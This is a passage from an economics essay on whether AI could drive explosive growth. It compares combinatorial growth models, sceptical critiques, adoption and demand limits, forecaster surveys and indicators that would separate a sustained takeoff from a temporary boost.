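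Erdil and Besiroglu find that the predicted growth rate falls only slightly if AI workers become available a few years after the investment in them. But that calculation covers the time it takes to build known machines. A clinical trial or a fatigue test of a new alloy delays the discovery itself, and every later invention that uses it. Growth can reach a singularity only if the time between one generation of inventions and the next shrinks towards zero, so a minimum duration for such tests would rule one out, although growth could still be very fast.

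### The limits to explosive growth

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, questions the returns that these models assume. It argues that the models are on a "knife edge", where growth fades if returns to everything the economy can accumulate are slightly too low, and output races to infinity if they are slightly too high.

Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 for β, which seems to leave a comfortable margin, assumes that doubling research effort always raises technology by 25%. That figure is an estimate from decades when people did the research, and FAI predicts that the return will fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. If doubling research effort raised technology by only 7%, β would have to be above 0.9. Nobody has measured the return for research by AI, so existing data can't settle the point.

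FAI adds that increasing returns in one business do not guarantee increasing returns across the economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits in better pizza-making may grow faster and faster until people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and its ideas about pizza may not help with making those. A combinatorial model assumes no such limit when it gives any two goods the same chance of combining successfully.

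The essay also draws on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, with rare jumps in pace after technologies such as electricity. FAI expects AI to cause another such jump, followed by a return to slower growth at a much higher standard of living. In the tenfold example, constant additions correspond to θ = 2 with fixed research effort, and growth returns to 2% after 45 years, when output is ten times as high. This is a large effect for a sceptical position, and well within the range that the evidence on θ allows.

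### Demand and adoption

Very fast growth also requires people to want the extra output. FAI points out that a car collector doesn't drive every car he owns, since there are only 24 hours in a day. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude, with no new technology. A lack of wants is therefore unlikely to hold back growth in the early years of an explosion. But if AI replaces people's labour, they may not have the income to buy what they want.

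Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list five things that they think must all hold:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things it automates.
- Firms invest enough to produce the output, and somebody buys it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

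Combinatorial models bear only on the last of these, technological progress. It may not be necessary, since an economy with fixed technology can grow by 30% a year in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. But without it, growth depends even more on rapid automation and investment.

Good ideas can also fail to spread. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), starts from Fort and colleagues' finding that US firms now get more patents per research dollar, yet grow more slowly once their patents are taken into account. If a shortage of ideas didn't cause the slowdown, millions of AI researchers might not end it. EIG suggests other causes, including slower diffusion from leading firms to others, weaker growth in the workforce, and regulation or lobbying that protects large incumbents. Fort and colleagues' results partly support forecasts of explosive growth, because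 they imply a lower θ for patents and the link from a firm's patents to its growth has stayed fairly stable. But they also count against those forecasts, because trends common to all firms have held growth down.

Governments could deliberately slow adoption. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the gains would be so large and the cost of training AI keeps falling. They cite England's failure to stop smugglers from taking industrial machines and skilled workers out of the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. This example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading between countries, but it is weaker evidence about rules on its use, such as a requirement for human supervision in hospitals.

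### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and co-authors, reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 experts on AI from industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. Although the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, they expected US growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-run forecasts.

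*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, gives scenarios instead of a single forecast. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

| Source | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | less than half a percentage point extra by 2030 |
| Median in each group surveyed | 2.5% |
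| Jones and Tonetti, typical pace of US business | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline for the next 10 to 15 years | 4% to 5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, pace of the computer industry | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% by 2030 |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% by 2040 |

Some people at AI companies expect faster growth than most economists do. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10% to 15%, and an Anthropic researcher who tells people to prepare for the economy to double, perhaps yearly, in the 2030s. Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. They point out that even growth of 4.7% a year would double output in 15 years.

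Output per person in the leading economies still grows by around 2% a year. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists expect growth to continue and consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession. The current boom in AI investment adds to output whether or not AI ever speeds up invention.

None of these forecasts appears to use the number of possible combinations or an estimate of how often they succeed. They differ because of other inputs, above all the speed and extent of automation. The same is true of more cautious work. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points to yearly productivity growth over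 the next decade, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.7.

Clancy doubts that growth models can apply to an explosion at all. In AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, he notes that ten years of 20% annual growth would fit in about 90 years of ordinary progress, roughly the change from covered wagons to rocket ships. The simplifications economists make for an economy growing at 2% may not suit such rapid change.

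### Telling a takeoff from a temporary boost

Korinek told Axios, for *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that we will learn in the next year or two how fast AI's capabilities improve, how quickly businesses adopt it and how much productivity rises where they adopt it. All of this helps to measure the size of the boost, but other observations would be better evidence of whether it will last.

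| Observation | Favours a takeoff | Favours a temporary boost |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in useful inventions in a field where AI tools and research effort stay the same | steady or rising | falling within a few years |
| Efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative AI research effort | more than one doubling, repeatedly | less than one doubling |
| Time and cost of physical tests | keep falling as inventions multiply | level off while untested designs pile up |
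| Share of spending on work that only people can do | shrinks towards zero | stops shrinking, or rises |
| Fast productivity growth | spreads to construction, care and energy | stays in software and research |

The condition in the first row, that tools and effort stay the same, matters because steady improvements in AI could hide the fact that a boost to growth is fading. With a θ of 1.5 and fixed research effort, growth would stay at 20% if AI raised the success probability by a further 10% every year, but would start to fall as soon as those improvements stopped.

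If growth did jump to 20% and AI then stopped improving, five years of data would distinguish some values of θ. Growth would have fallen to 13% with a θ of 1.5 and stayed at 20% with a θ of 1. With a θ of 0.9, which leads to blow-up, it would have risen only to 22%, a difference that an ordinary business cycle could hide. The effects of weak links could take far longer to appear. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one that never will.
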